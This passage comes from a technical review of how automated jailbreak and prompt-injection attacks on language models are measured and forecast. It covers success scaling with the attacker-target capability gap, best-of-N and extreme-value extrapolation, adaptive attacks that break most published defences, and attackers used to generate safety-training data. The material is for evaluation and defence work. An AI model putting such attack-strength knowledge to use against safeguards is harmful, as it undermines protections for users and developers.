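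They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose roughly in a straight line with its score. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Taking the best method for each pair, the median curve across targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

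where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), and the gap is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. An attacker that scores 50% is one unit behind a target that scores 73%. The curve predicts these success rates:

| Capability gap | Predicted ASR@25 |
|---|---|
| Attacker ahead by 1 | 72% |
| Equal | 31% |
| Attacker behind by 1 | 7% |
| Attacker behind by 2 | 1.4% |

The curve for the Qwen2.5 family of targets also closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that weren't used to fit it. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores suggested, probably because of their safety training, and the median curve leaves them out. The formula is also unreliable for very low success rates. Panfilov and colleagues report that measured success stayed at or below 20% when the attacker was more than 3.5 units behind,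 where the median curve predicts about 0.1%.

### Why a ranking can change with the target

The S-shape alone can hide a difference between attackers. Against a very weak target both succeed nearly every time, and against a very strong one both nearly always fail. Fine-tuning can also change the order. Suppose an attacker scores 46% on MMLU-Pro, and training against weak targets multiplies its odds of success by about seven, but only on targets like those. Its rival is a prompted attacker that scores 62%. The median curve then gives:

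| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Small attacker, prompted | Small attacker, fine-tuned | Large attacker, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 84% | 68% |
| 80% | 3% | 3% | 9% |

The fine-tuned attacker clearly wins on the weak target but loses on the strong one. If the full benefit of training had carried over, the fine-tuned attacker would have reached a 19% success rate on the strong target and won there too. So the result there depends on how well the training transfers, which a test on weak targets can't measure. A small test on strong targets might not show which attacker is better either, because with 50 requests, success rates of 3% and 9% mean one or two successes against four or five.

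Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not describe specially trained attackers, since training could make a model much better at attacking without changing its MMLU-Pro score. Among their prompted methods, PAIR and TAP did better overall, but the other two often had higher success rates on the more robust targets.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* shows a similar change with trained attackers. It gave three attackers 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge:

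| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, trained on Llama 3 8B | 100% | 75.2% |
| Random changes to the request's text | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, trained with RL | 98.7% | 99.97% |

ADV-LLM was slightly ahead of the random changes on a close relative of the model it had trained on, but 17 points behind on GPT-4.1 mini. A second judge ranked these two attackers in the same order on both targets. Jailbreak-R1 did very well on both, so training an attacker doesn't always make it transfer poorly. Each request got 1,000 attempts, so false positives may have raised all of these figures.

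General claims therefore need several targets, including some that are at least as capable as the attacker. The number of targets limits the evidence just as the number of goals does. If two attackers are equally good on average, one of them will win on all five independent targets about 6% of the time, and models from the same family are hardly independent. Wallace and colleagues aim for a demanding form of generality, a "drop-in" attacker that works on any target, including future models and kinds of agent not seen in training. Goals need the same variety, since Padmakumar and colleagues found a much smaller lead on new goals than on training goals.

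### From a hundred attempts to thousands

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as a determined attacker might, so several papers try to predict success over many attempts from results on fewer. The simplest method measures the success rate p for each goal and estimates the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N. This underestimates risk because a goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets a predicted success rate of zero for any N, even if its true rate is one in 500.

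*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* avoids this by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates of all the goals together. If n is the number of attempts measured and N the number of interest, its prediction is

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted distribution. If ASR@100 is 80% and α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of goals that remain unachieved, so ASR@1,000 is 90% and ASR@10,000 is 95%. Using 100 attempts per goal to predict ASR@1,000, the method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the simple one.

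In the same paper, the ranking again depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on the first attempt, but the random text changes overtook it by the fifteenth. Each fitted α applies only to one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of goals, so a tester can't reuse a value from another study.

In Biroli's rival model, the hardest goals are rarer than a beta distribution implies, so the share of unachieved goals eventually falls faster than the beta formula predicts. The beta method's results support this, since nine of its twelve predictions of ASR@1,000 were too low. Biroli's predictions of the share of requests that had still not succeeded after as many as 10,000 attempts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and nearly 2 for the beta method on two Qwen models.

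However, Biroli's predictions required three times as many target calls as the attack they predicted. The fit used 300 replies to each of 100 variations of a request, or 30,000 calls per request. It tests the theory well but wouldn't save a tester any calls. The predictions also depend on the judge. On the same replies, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another 0.3%, and people agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's, so a forecast can accurately predict what a judge will flag and still be far from the rate of real harm.

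The number of goals also limits what the curve can show. Once the attacker has achieved every goal except the hardest, the rest of the curve describes only that goal. Biroli found that this explained an apparent change in the scaling law at large budgets, so with more goals the change would have appeared after more attempts.

### Forecasting from prompts that haven't worked yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates over the number of different prompts instead of the number of repeated attempts at a goal. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the target's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never worked may still have a measurable probability of one in a million, which gives the tester more information than a record of failures.

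Their method fits a straight line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample, plotting −log(−log p) against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. It then extends the line to rarer prompts. This scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows.

For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method extrapolates that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The best in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have recorded no successes.

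Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how likely the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful answer. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later also made reliable forecasts with extreme value theory, but only for a set of prompts a little more than twice the size of its sample.

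They also used the forecasts to choose between two attackers, a cheap model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts identified the better value in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that was more often the better value. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A tester could make a similar forecast before paying to train an attacker, but would first need a sample of prompts from an attacker trained in the same way.

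### When the attacker adapts

All these forecasts assume that later attempts come from the same distribution as earlier ones. A fine-tuned attacker can meet this condition if its weights stay fixed during the test and it samples each attack independently, as ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 did. An attacker that learns from the target's replies does not meet it, which is why Biroli excludes methods like PAIR. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the target.

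Suppose an attacker's success rate is 0.1% per attempt. The formula for independent attempts gives it a 10% chance of success within 100 attempts and 63% within 1,000. But if the attacker discovers an approach on its 200th attempt that works 20% of the time, it will almost certainly succeed within another 20 attempts. No one could have predicted this from the first 100 attempts. If the approach also works on other goals, they will all become easy at about the same time, so averaging over many goals doesn't smooth out the jump in success rate.

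Defences can look much stronger against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With Qwen3-4B as the target model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. Some defences that looked among the best against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), one adaptive attack succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended agent and still succeeded 35% to 40% of the time against two defences.

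To claim that a target is safe against an adaptive attacker for 1,000 calls, evaluators need to run complete 1,000-call searches, repeated with different seeds. A shorter search can show that the target fails earlier, but if it finds no failure, the target could still fail on a later call.

### People as attackers

Real attackers adapt, and they aren't limited to the methods in a paper. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Human red-teamers collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is robust.

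The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if any of the competition's more than 500 participants broke it. It is a reasonable estimate of what a large crowd could do, but not of what one person could do. In the other study, by contrast, GPT-Red did much better than people. The two studies used different targets, scenarios and automated attackers, so neither supports a general ranking of people and models.

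Panfilov and colleagues use their curve to forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective as targets improve. They represent a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which gives a predicted success rate of 31% against an equally capable target and 11% against one that scores 95%. This forecast is speculative because it assumes that people attack about as well as a language model with the same score using those four methods. The researchers point out that people also reuse what they discover on one goal when they attempt the next, which those methods don't do.

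An automated attacker can also do better than a real one would. GPT-Red's tools could show it the target's full sequence of actions, which an outsider usually can't see. A fair estimate of what outsiders could achieve would give the attacker only an outsider's access, and compare its successes with those of people working under the same limits. But a review of a large public red-teaming event, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, argues that red teaming can't effectively assess the harms that arise when people use a system in everyday settings.

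### Measuring a target and training it

The best attacker for measuring a target may not be the best for making it safer. For measurement, the tester wants the strongest attack possible within a stated budget and a target that stays the same throughout. To compare two targets, the tester should also give the attacker the same chance to learn about both. An attacker trained on only one could exaggerate that target's weakness relative to the other.

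For safety training, a varied set of prompts matters more than a high success rate. *Active Attacks* compared attackers as sources of training data. It trained copies of four small target models to refuse each attacker's prompts, then measured how often they resisted attacks from a range of attackers:

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| Few-shot attacker | 52.3% |
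| Supervised attacker | 55.8% |
| Ordinary RL | 81.5% |
| RL with a reward for novelty | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The results for the few-shot and supervised attackers were too close to tell apart, given the variation between the three seeds. Prompts from the RL attackers were much more useful, but most of the attackers in the comparison were trained with RL. This probably helped targets that had been trained on similar attacks.

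The method the paper is named after periodically trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarts the attacker from its original weights. Old attacks stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to look for new ones. The method took only 6% more computation than the standard GFlowNet. It would be a poor way to measure the original target's vulnerability, because the attacker spends most of its training on versions that have already learned to resist some attacks.

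Using the same attacker to train and test a target creates a problem similar to using the same judge for training and scoring. After a target has trained on an attacker's prompts, a low success rate for that attacker may show only that the target has learned to recognize its style. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to make beating automated attacks the goal of a defence. A developer can keep at least one strong attacker out of safety training and use it only to test the finished model.
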